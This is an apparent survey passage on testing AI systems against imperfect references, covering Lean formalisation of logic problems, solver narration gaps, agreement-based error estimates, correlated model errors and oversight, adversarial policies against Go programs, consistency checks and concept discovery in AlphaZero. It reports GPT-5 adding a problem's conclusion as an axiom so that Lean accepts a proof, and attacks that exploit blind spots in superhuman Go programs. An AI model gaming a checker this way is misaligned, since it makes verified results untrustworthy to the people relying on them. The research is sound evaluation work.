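A model translating logic problems from everyday language into Lean has more freedom than one translating mathematics. Lean's library already defines real numbers and prime numbers, but it has no definition of "a design by Max". The model has to introduce such terms itself and write the premises as axioms, so it could also add an axiom that makes the proof easy. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 do this on 303 logic problems in everyday language. Each problem asks whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain given the premises.

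In one version, the model wrote the translation and the proof together. The researchers sometimes told it which answer to prove, asking it to prove the conclusion in one run and the negation in another. If the translation is faithful, at most one of these should be provable, unless the premises contradict each other. In a further condition, the researchers hinted to the model that a literal translation might not be enough.

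The models showed no evidence of systematic gaming. When told to prove a particular answer, they reported failure in 40–76% of cases instead of forcing a proof. When they could choose their own answer and settled on true or false, they were right 94–98% of the time.

Lean accepted the proofs for 124 wrong answers, and a language model acting as judge found the translation faithful in 95 of them. A valid proof from faithfully translated premises should not lead to a wrong answer, so in these 95 cases either the problem or its official answer must be flawed, or the judge missed a mistake. Kim and colleagues found seven problems with contradictory premises, one with an incorrect label, and a mistranslation that the judge had overlooked.

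In the other version, the model first wrote the translation and then had to write a proof without changing it. Accuracy on true and false answers fell to 70–91%. GPT-5 added axioms during the proof stage in 107 cases. In 59 of the 105 that the researchers analysed, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. These additions tended to follow failed attempts at a real proof. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the translation at that stage, but it sometimes mistranslated the premises in the first stage.

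Separating the stages therefore changed where the errors occurred. GPT-5's additions are easy to find by comparing the two stages, but DeepSeek-R1's mistranslations are harder to detect because both stages contain the same mistake and the proof is valid.

### When the solver and the benchmark use different logics

A reference can also disagree with a benchmark when neither is wrong. Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, wanted to use Lean's verdicts as training rewards and first compared them with the official answers to 187 logic questions. Fixed rules translated the questions into Lean, so the disagreements could not have come from a language model misreading a question. Lean confirmed 104 of the 105 answers labelled true (99.0%), but only 30 of the 82 labelled false (36.6%).

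The benchmark makes a *closed-world* assumption: it labels a claim false if the claim does not follow from the premises. Lean confirms that a claim is false only if there is a proof of its negation. Suppose the premises are that Anna is at work and that the office light is on whenever she is at work. It follows that the light is on. Without the second premise, the benchmark would label that claim false, but Lean could prove neither the claim nor its negation. Bao and colleagues removed an essential rule in this way from some problems, and Lean confirmed none of the 20 "false" answers to them.

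The low figure therefore does not mean that Lean was wrong about the other 52 answers labelled false. Bao and colleagues' solution is to use Lean only for claims that follow from the premises. For the rest, they use a simple program that applies the rules until they produce no new conclusions.

Contradictory premises cause a different problem. The researchers gave GPT-4o sets of premises such as "A", "A implies B" and "not B". It often pointed out the contradiction and then concluded B anyway. A checker that examined only the last step would accept this conclusion, because B follows from "A" and "A implies B". Checking the whole argument would not catch the mistake either, because in classical logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction. The checker also has to test whether the premises are consistent.

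### From the solver's verdict to the model's answer

Once a solver has reached a verdict, a language model often explains it to the user. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) divides the process into formalising the question, deciding it and narrating the result. The solver's certificate covers only the deciding stage.

The final stage can go wrong even for a yes-or-no question. To check whether a property always holds, a program may have the solver search for a counterexample. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no counterexample exists, so the property holds. A model can quote this result correctly and then conclude that the property fails. Huang and Deng found that misleading text in a model's input could cause this error even though the solver's result was correct.

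A check that only tests whether the model quoted the verdict correctly would miss this error. Huang and Deng prove that a reliable check must compare the model's final conclusion with the verdict. Any program that can do this can also work out the right conclusion itself, so its conclusion may as well replace the model's. Replacing it prevents the error for yes-or-no answers, provided the question was formalized correctly.

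Kim and colleagues observed similar gaps without any misleading input. In one problem, a premise was about winning at a place, while the conclusion was about winning at an event. GPT-5 could not connect the two, so it added the conclusion as an axiom. Lean accepted the proof, but GPT-5 rightly rejected the axiom as illegitimate and answered "uncertain". In another problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. Its written reasoning concluded "uncertain", but it answered "true" for no apparent reason. The correct answer was "false". A reader could not have inferred either model's answer from the result of checking its proof.

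It is harder to ensure that an explanation is correct than a yes-or-no answer, because a program cannot compute the explanation from the verdict alone. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs in Lean and gives feedback in ordinary language. If the system silently repaired a flawed argument, the student would not learn of the mistake. It therefore shows its interpretation of each step in plain language next to the student's own version, so the student can notice a misreading before trusting the verdict. But this interpretation is also a translation, and an error in it could make a misread step look right.

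## Testing a model when no reference is known to be better

A proof assistant can check a prover far more capable than itself, but nobody has such a checker for most chess positions or for forecasts of future events. For those, researchers have compared models with references they believed to be stronger. Once a model is about as good as its reference, either could be wrong when they disagree. For instance, AlphaZero's falling agreement with Stockfish 8's threats term could not by itself show which of the two judged threats better.

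### What agreement can show

Suppose a model and a reference answer the same yes-or-no questions, such as whether White is winning. The reference is wrong with probability e, the model with probability m, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − e)(1 − m) + em

With error rates of 5% and 2%, the two systems would agree on 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 93.2% of questions, whichever system has the lower error rate. A perfect reference and a model that is wrong 6.8% of the time would also agree on 93.2% of questions. A researcher who treats the reference as ground truth would therefore put the model's error rate at 6.8%, even if it is really 2%.

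Agreement can still rank several models against each other. The formula equals (1 − e) − m(1 − 2e), which falls as m rises if the reference does better than guessing. *Poor-Supervised Evaluation for SuperLLM via Mutual Consistency* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that, with unlimited questions and independent errors, the better model always agrees more with the reference. This holds even for models that are better than the reference, but the ranking does not show which models those are.

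A third system makes it possible to work out everyone's error rate. For each pair, let c = 2 × agreement − 1. A little algebra turns this into a product:

c₁₂ = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

Multiplying c₁₂ by c₁₃ and dividing by c₂₃ cancels everything that involves systems 2 and 3, which leaves

1 − 2e₁ = √(c₁₂ · c₁₃ / c₂₃)

Take error rates of 5%, 2% and 10%. The pairs agree on 93.2% (systems 1 and 2), 86.0% (1 and 3) and 88.4% (2 and 3) of questions, so the values of c are 0.864, 0.720 and 0.768. The square root of 0.864 × 0.720 / 0.768 is 0.9, which gives e₁ = 5%. The corresponding formulas for the other two systems give 2% and 10%. Nobody needed to know a single correct answer. (Error rates of 95%, 98% and 90% would produce the same agreement, so one has to assume that the systems are better than chance.)

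Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, use the same kind of product structure for larger groups of systems. *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024), which covers three systems, also allows each system's accuracy to differ between questions whose correct answer is yes and those whose correct answer is no. It relates these accuracies to how often each of the eight possible combinations of answers occurs.

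*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) objects to the square root because it is often irrational, whereas a system's error rate on a finite test must be a whole number of errors divided by the number of questions. This is not a serious problem for someone who only wants to estimate the long-run rate, but it is a reminder that systems are almost never exactly independent on a particular set of questions.

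### When systems share their errors

Shared errors distort these estimates, but the results can still look reasonable. Suppose that half of system 2's errors are on questions that system 1 also gets wrong. Systems 1 and 2 then agree on 95% of questions instead of 93.2%, and the formula gives error rates of 4.1%, 1.0% and 10.8%. The estimate for system 2 is about half its true error rate, and the estimate for system 3 is too high.

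The formula can even reverse the models' ranking. Two references from the same family might each get 10% of questions wrong and always make the same mistakes, while a new model gets 2% wrong, independently of them. The formula would then estimate an error rate of zero for both references and 11.6% for the new model.

Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often two models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions. For 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs agreed about 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers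 accounted for company and architecture.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. This is a problem for methods such as debate and weak supervision, in which models help judge or train other models.

Some of this overlap comes from the questions. If one wrong option is especially tempting, models with nothing else in common may all choose it. A mistake in the answer key would also look like a shared error, because two models that both gave the right answer would be marked as making the same mistake. This would affect accurate models most, since they make few real errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) addresses the problem of tempting options by comparing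 each pair of models with a baseline estimated from other models' wrong answers to the same questions.

Shared errors are a problem for anyone who wants to use several models as a reference, and their cause hardly matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

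The evidence from forecasting is harder to interpret because even perfect forecasters would have highly correlated errors. If two forecasters correctly gave an event an 80% chance and it didn't happen, both would be off by the same amount. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three language models on 568 questions, compared with 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters. This suggests that the models are unusually alike, but some of the similarity could come from accurate probabilities.

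Shared errors also affect language models that grade other models. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading the rest. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, which got credit for repeating the grading model's mistakes, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones, which lost credit when they were right and the grading model was wrong. In Goel and colleagues' example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama model scored higher, 51% to 41%, on a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers.

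Yuan and colleagues had the same difficulty with 16 language models on mathematics problems. When they picked one model at random as the reference, the ranking was unstable and sometimes ran opposite to the true one. They got much better results by using all the models as references, giving more weight to those that agreed most with the others, and dropping the weakest. Across several tasks, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.98 with the models' true scores. But the method favours models that agree with the majority, so it could underrate a model that is right where the others share a mistake.

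### Settling a disagreement

Researchers can try to find out which system is right about a particular position instead of estimating overall error rates. Letting an engine search longer usually helps, but the engine's own assessments determine where it searches, so a mistaken one can steer it away from the moves that would correct the mistake. Maharaj and colleagues gave Leela the corrected version of Plaskett's puzzle, in which White can force mate. After searching 60 million positions, Leela still put White's winning chances at about 6%. It had devoted 92.5% of the search to a capture on e3 and only 7.4% to the winning knight check.

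More search can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compared KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, with a program that solves certain endgames exactly. With a strong network, KataGo's success rate first rose with more search, then began to fall. In one problem, it chose a winning move after a moderate search but switched to a losing move after a longer one. Its estimates for the two moves were too close to distinguish them.

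Another approach is to play the position out. If the model rates a position as won for White and the reference rates it as drawn, the model can play White against the reference. A win for White would show that the reference could not hold the draw it predicted, though a better defender might have. A draw might only mean that the model made a mistake later. In one collection of positions that the solver had proved to be won, Husna and Müller found that KataGo beat the solver only 90.8% of the time, so anyone relying on those games would have misjudged about one position in eleven.

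The most reliable approach is to test only on positions with exact answers, as *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) does when it uses endgame tablebases to grade human players.

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, applied this to Leela. They tested it on every three-piece and four-piece position in nine types of ending where the choice of move could change the result. A move counted as a mistake only if it gave away a win or turned a draw into a loss, so a slow win was as good as a fast one. They compared an early network with a strong one, each with and without a short search. Adding up their counts for the six four-piece endings, about 20.6 million positions, gives these error rates:

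| | Network alone | With a search of 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early network | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong network | 0.23% | 0.003% |

In the three-piece endings, the strong network with search made no mistakes. But the averages obscure some weaknesses. In endings with a queen against a rook, the strong network alone went wrong in 0.15% of winning positions but in 2% of drawn ones, which are much rarer. Search also made play worse in a few positions. In one, the network alone preferred a winning pawn move, but searches of up to 1,600 simulations chose a king move that only draws. Leela switched back to the pawn move permanently after about 2,700 simulations.

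Exact answers can also show which of two engines is the better reference, though this may depend on the type of position. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, tested both engines without search. In winning positions with a rook on each side, Stockfish made a mistake 1.63% of the time and Leela 0.23%. With a queen and rook against a pawn, Stockfish did better, with a mistake rate of 0.26% against Leela's 1.14%. A researcher who settled every disagreement in favour of the engine with the better overall record would therefore rely on the less accurate engine in some types of endings.

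Good results with four pieces on the board are only weak evidence about a crowded middlegame. A strong playing record is also weak evidence that a system plays almost perfectly. Husna and Müller give the example of Awari, a board game in which experts considered two leading programs almost perfect. Other researchers later solved the game and found that the programs chose a correct move in only 82% and 87% of cases.

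### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

An average error rate can also hide a mistake that an opponent can provoke at will. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then captures the ring because KataGo doesn't detect the danger in time.

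Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. The program that discovered it loses to amateurs but beats KataGo, which beats the best professionals, so no single scale of strength can predict all of these results.

The attack also worked, without further training, on other superhuman Go programs. If a researcher had used one of those programs to check KataGo's judgement of such a ring, both programs might well have agreed and been wrong.

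The weakness has proved difficult to repair. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. For the first, KataGo's developers had added positions from the attack to its training, but new attackers still beat the updated versions. For the second, the researchers trained a defender through nine rounds against successively newer attackers. Another new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, won 81% of games against it at a moderate search setting. The third defence, a different type of network, also lost to ring attacks. Human players find the variants of the ring similar and about equally easy to handle.

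These attacks required thousands of games against a copy of the program, and researchers could tell from the final score that KataGo had made mistakes. Most tasks have no final score that can be used to detect mistakes this way.

### Consistency checks

Errors can also show up as contradictions between answers. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) used logical constraints between categories to detect these contradictions. If one classifier labels an animal a cat and another labels it a dog, at least one must be wrong. They combined such constraints with rates of agreement to estimate accuracy to within a few percentage points on four data sets.

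Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, developed this idea for models that may be better than any available judge. Each check is a rule of the form

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are inputs, and f gives the model's answers. P is a relation between the inputs that a person can verify, and Q is a relation that the correct answers must satisfy when P holds. For example, if two chess positions are mirror images, a person can know that their correct evaluations must be equal without knowing the evaluation itself.

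Fluri and colleagues tested Leela, with a search of 400 positions, on four rules:

- **Forced move:** if a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the evaluation.
- **Board transformation:** without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board should not change the evaluation.
- **Position mirroring:** giving White's setup to Black and Black's to White, with the other player now to move, should not change the mover's prospects.
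- **Recommended move:** playing the move that Leela itself considers best should leave the evaluation about the same.

Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The table shows how often they shifted by more than a given amount:

| Rule | Positions tested | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
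| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

A shift of 0.5 is a quarter of the scale, the difference between an even position and one with an expected score of 75%. Such failures occur in only 0.09% of the 200,000 positions, but that is still about 180 positions. They can also lose games. In a position from a master-level game, Leela rated Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended a rook move. That move gives White a chance to mate, and in the position after it, Leela rated Black's chances at 0%.

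The board-transformation tests used randomly generated positions without pawns, which hardly ever occur in master games, while the other tests used positions from a game database. The higher failure rate may therefore be due more to the unusual positions than to the rule.

Increasing the search eightfold, to 3,200 positions, reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The researchers also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies the positions that produce the largest contradictions. With a search of 1,600 positions, random sampling found shifts above 0.5 in 0.05% of cases, and three runs of the algorithm found them in 0.2% to 0.5%. So a low failure rate on random positions does not mean that large errors are hard to find deliberately.

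### What a violation proves

Suppose Leela evaluates a position at 0.6 and its mirror image, from the same player's point of view, at −0.1. The correct value is the same for both, so the two errors must add up to at least 0.7, and one of the evaluations must be off by at least 0.35. But the contradiction does not show which evaluation is wrong, or whether both are. To find out, researchers need evidence about the position itself, such as a tablebase or a deeper search.

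Passing a check also doesn't show that the answers are right. A program that rated every position as exactly even would pass all four chess tests. A program would also pass if its errors were consistent with the rules being tested. For example, mirroring the position won't reveal that a program overrates bishops equally for both sides. By default, KataGo averages its move probabilities over rotated and reflected boards, which should make them more consistent across those boards, but it still lost to the ring attack. Fluri and colleagues warn that passing such simple checks does not justify absolute trust in a model.

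Researchers could test more rules, but making a model satisfy some of them may not help with the others. Fluri and colleagues also tested language models on forecasts. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 20 percentage points in 10.9% of cases. When the researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and answer both together, that share fell to 2.9%. But strong contradictions between its answers to rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and violations of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%.

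### Checks on forecasts

Consistency checks suit forecasting because the correct answers may not be available for years. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended the method to ten rules and compared the results with what later happened. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, and for some rules about conditional probabilities the correlation was above 0.9. The researchers then built a forecaster that adjusts its answers to remove contradictions. Its forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment but not on others, and they did not become more accurate. Better forecasters seem to be both more consistent and more accurate, but making a forecaster's answers consistent does not give it better information.

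Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency as the amount a trader could earn by betting against the forecasts. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses a similar measure that accounts for all the logical relations in a set of questions. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens, and one exists exactly when no probability distribution fits all the forecasts.

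In one example, a model forecast the next day's return on a stock. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third but come to only 0.7833. At these probabilities, a trader who bets a third of a unit on each of the two narrow ranges, and a third against the wide one, earns about 0.011 units whatever the return turns out to be.

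Among 15 models, the guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 to 0.199 per unit staked. Accuracy varied much less, but it ranked the models in a very similar order (correlation 0.91). Coherence also depended on the prompt. Irrelevant details could increase the guaranteed profit tenfold for the model that Andrews and Sarkar studied most closely. They stress that a forecaster can be perfectly coherent but inaccurate, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

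Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested newer models on problems with exact answers, which made it possible to see which side of a contradiction was wrong. In one type of problem, a model reads a news source's track record and estimates the probability that its latest claim is true. In separate conversations, it also estimates how likely the source is to be careful, and how likely the claim is to be true if the source is careful and if it is careless. Suppose it gives 70% for a careful source, and 90% and 50% for the claim in the two cases. Its direct estimate should then be

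0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came closest to following this rule, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Some other models had much larger gaps, for different reasons. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap. GLM's varied around zero as Potash reworded the questions, so averaging several answers would remove much of it, while Gemini's gaps mostly persisted.

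In all seven models, the direct estimate tended to have a larger error when the gap between the two estimates was larger, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. This is partly a mathematical necessity, since two estimates that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. A large gap is still a useful warning when nobody knows the answer, but it does not show which estimate to keep. When Gemini's two estimates were far apart, the one calculated from the parts was closer to the truth in 64% of cases. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct estimate was usually closer.

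## Extracting and teaching what AlphaZero knows beyond human experts

If AlphaZero plays better than any human partly because it has concepts that humans lack, then probes trained on people's labels or on Stockfish's handwritten terms will miss those concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, used AlphaZero's own tree search instead. They looked for something inside the network that increases along the line of play the search rates higher, then tried to teach what they found to four of the world's best players. They published a journal version in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

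### Learning from a better and a worse line

Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a vector v, with one weight for each activation in a layer. Like a linear probe, the vector gives every position a score. They first tested the method on known concepts, for which they had labelled positions.

To find advanced ideas, they compared two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 Elo points apart, which gives the stronger version an expected score of about 61%. They kept positions from AlphaZero's games in which the two networks preferred different moves, and took a better and several worse lines from the search in each position. A worse line is one with a lower estimated value or fewer visits. They then solved

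minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for all t ≤ T and j ≤ T̃

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the better line, and z⁻ₜ,ⱼ is the corresponding list for a worse line that branches off at step j. Under the inequality, the better line must score at least as high as each worse line at every step. The branches start at several steps, up to T̃ = T − 5, which leaves fewer vectors that fit by accident. If a concept matters only to one player, the inequalities cover only every second position. If the better line works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. The researchers ignored pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, because the choice between them may be arbitrary.

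Minimising ‖v‖₁ keeps most weights at zero, like the sparsity penalty in McGrath and colleagues' probes. Suppose a layer had only three activations, equal to (2, 1, 0) in the better line and (1, 1, 3) in the worse one, and the better line had to score higher by at least 1. The weights (1, 0, 0) would work, with scores of 2 and 1. But (0, 0, −1/3) also works, with scores of 0 and −1, and its absolute weights add up to only 1/3, so the optimisation picks it. (Some such margin is necessary, because a vector of zeros satisfies the inequalities as written.)

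One position yields perhaps a few dozen inequalities, far fewer than the number of weights to adjust, so some vector will almost always satisfy them, even if the lines differ for several unrelated reasons. Finding a vector is therefore very little evidence of a concept, and the method depends on how well it filters the candidate vectors.

### Filtering for teachability

The researchers reasoned that a real concept should help another player in new positions. For each vector, they collected *prototypes*, which are further positions where the search's better and worse lines satisfy the same inequalities. They randomly split these into training and test sets.

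The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero's network, the latest one whose top move matched the teacher's in fewer than 20% of prototypes. The researchers trained it to imitate the teacher's move probabilities on the training set, then measured how often the two agreed on the test set. As a control, they trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead.

Students improved more with prototypes than with random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of AlphaZero's normal training. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors.

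However, training on the prototypes also improved the students' moves in random positions more than training on random positions did. The prototypes may be good teaching material in general, perhaps because the choice of plan matters more in them than in a typical position. Training a student on one concept's prototypes and testing it on another's would show how much of the benefit is specific to the concept.

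### Filtering for novelty

To decide which layers to search, Schut and colleagues compared the activations of AlphaZero's network on its own games with those on grandmasters' games. They measured the *rank* of each set of activations, which is the number of independent directions it spans. A position doesn't increase the rank if its activations are a weighted sum of those already in the set. They used 17,184 positions, more than the number of activations in any layer.

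| Layer | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| 23 | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games span about 5% more directions at layer 19 and 3% more at layer 23, so the researchers focused on those layers. They argue that the extra directions do not come from a greater variety of positions, because the input rank is slightly lower for AlphaZero's games. This argument is weak because two collections can have almost the same input rank and still contain very different kinds of positions, for instance from different openings.

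They then gave each vector a novelty score. They computed a set of basis vectors for each collection and rebuilt v as closely as possible from the first k of them:

novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢ(human)‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢ(AlphaZero)‖²

If the human basis leaves an error of 0.5 and AlphaZero's leaves 0.3, the novelty is 0.2. A vector passed only if AlphaZero's basis did better for every k tested. This removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the first filter, so 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters.

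The comparison favours AlphaZero's basis from the start, because the vectors come from AlphaZero's games. Human games are also an imperfect record of human knowledge, because a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely appears in play or that opponents usually prevent.

### A retreat and a provocation

In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king on f8. Most players would continue the attack by taking on h5 with a rook, but AlphaZero moves the queen back to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This eases the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but according to Schut and colleagues it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

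In another example, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, which provokes Black to push a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. Several moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, and stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

In a second puzzle for this concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues concede that it is not immediately clear what the two positions have in common. Their graph of how the concept's vector relates to known concepts links it to space and to recapturing material. These links make the concept a little easier to describe, but the evidence that the puzzles share one idea still comes mainly from the vector used to select them.

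### The study with four grandmasters

All four participants had held world championship titles. The Lichess post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* lists them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had co-written McGrath and colleagues' earlier study, so at least one participant already knew AlphaZero's play well.

Each player worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. In Phase 1, they tried to solve four puzzles per concept, and in Phase 2 they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines. In Phase 3, they tried four new puzzles per concept. They never received a name or description of any concept. The reported total of 36 to 48 puzzles per player counts the Phase 1 puzzles again in Phase 2, so each player saw 24 to 32 different positions.

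| Player | Solved in Phase 1 | Solved in Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The journal version gives the last player's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16 rather than 7 of 15. Together, the players went from 13 correct answers to 24, and 5 of the 11 extra correct answers came from the first player. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

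Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. Of the 13 concepts, eight showed gains, three showed no change and two showed losses, for a net gain of eleven puzzles. If the concepts count as independent observations, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain might still be significant, but the evidence is much weaker than the published figure suggests. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept.

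### What the gains show

Schut and colleagues report no control group for the human participants, although they used a control for the student networks. Random allocation means that Phase 3 was not systematically easier, but with only four puzzles per concept, the phases could still differ greatly in difficulty by chance.

Practice could also explain some of the improvement. By the end of Phase 2, a player has learned that the solutions tend to be quiet, unnatural-looking moves, and can do better just by distrusting the obvious move. The researchers acknowledge this but think players of this strength are less susceptible because they routinely look for such moves. A second group that studied AlphaZero's solutions for *other* concepts before taking the same Phase 3 test could have shown whether practice was responsible.

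The scores measure agreement with AlphaZero's solutions, which is not quite the same as finding good moves. The preprint describes marking a correct move as wrong because the player's reasoning was wrong. This guards against lucky guesses but makes the result depend on how the researchers interpret the player's comments.

The Lichess post raises a different objection, using the bishop move to g5 as its example. Grandmasters already know that they can provoke a weakening pawn move. They may miss this instance because they don't calculate as far as the queen sacrifice that justifies it. If so, they lack calculating ability, and studying AlphaZero's lines would not teach them a new concept. The player who received this concept improved from 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4, but a gain of two puzzles is too small to show which explanation is right.

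*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) cites the study as showing that the concepts were "alien, but learnable", which is a stronger claim than these results support. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) describes a stricter test, in which a person has to predict the value of a machine's concept on new examples. Schut and colleagues' vectors would make such a test possible. A player could judge which of two lines scores higher on the concept, with equally surprising lines from other concepts mixed in. Someone who had only learned to expect strange moves would then do no better than chance.

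### Errors that the network and its search share

This method uses AlphaZero's judgement as the standard at every stage. Its search picks the better line, its network provides the student's training targets, and the grandmasters' answers count as correct when they match its moves. In both AlphaZero and Leela, the network's policy and value outputs guide the search, though the search can still correct the network, as it did for almost all of Leela's forgotten puzzles.

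Whether the search exposes an error therefore depends on whether the error persists in the later positions it reaches. If the network overlooks an undefended piece, the loss appears a move or two later and the search finds it. If the network overrates a certain kind of blocked position, the position will probably still be blocked ten moves later and the network will still overrate it. The search then compares inflated values and may mark the wrong line as better. It may also explore the key move too little, as Leela did in Plaskett's puzzle.

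Neither filter would remove a concept based on such an error. A student network can copy a bad habit as well as a good one, and a mistake that only AlphaZero makes would count as novel because human games don't contain it. A grandmaster who adopted the mistake would have scored higher in Phase 3.

The preprint describes checking AlphaZero's value estimates by letting it play against itself. This can reveal errors that become obvious later in the game, but the same network plays both sides, so if it overlooks a defence when playing one side, it will usually miss it when playing the other. A deep search by an unrelated engine would be a better check.

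### Later attempts in chess

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) looks for reusable ideas without examining the engine's internals. In its method, BinProp, a language model writes small programs that each test a position for one property, or *motif*. BinProp keeps a motif if it holds more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones and does not largely duplicate another. For example, the player to move is ahead in material in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. To explain a move, BinProp selects motifs that tend to hold after that move but not after a weaker alternative.

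The researchers tested the motifs on new positions from Stockfish's continuations. Some of these were *nearby negatives*, in which the player starts with the right move but loses the advantage through a later mistake. A motif such as "Black has a pawn on d6" may separate the two original moves but fails because it also holds in the nearby negatives. A motif's score is the lowest of its accuracies on good positions, bad positions and nearby negatives.

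With Claude Fable 5 as the language model, BinProp scored 0.296, compared with 0.031 when the model proposed motifs directly. Both scores are below the average of about 0.35 that a program would get by answering at random for each position. Random answers would rarely fail a whole group, whereas a real feature of the board often holds in all the similar positions at once. Fifteen titled players compared BinProp's explanations with the direct ones and preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 judgements. The 95% confidence interval was 48.5% to 70.9%, which includes 50%, or no preference.

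BinProp also works for Go, draughts and shogi. Many of its most common chess motifs, such as extra material or a pair of bishops, are textbook knowledge, so the results show how to test explanations more than they provide new ideas. Press and Golubev state that their score does not measure whether a motif matches the engine's internal reasoning.

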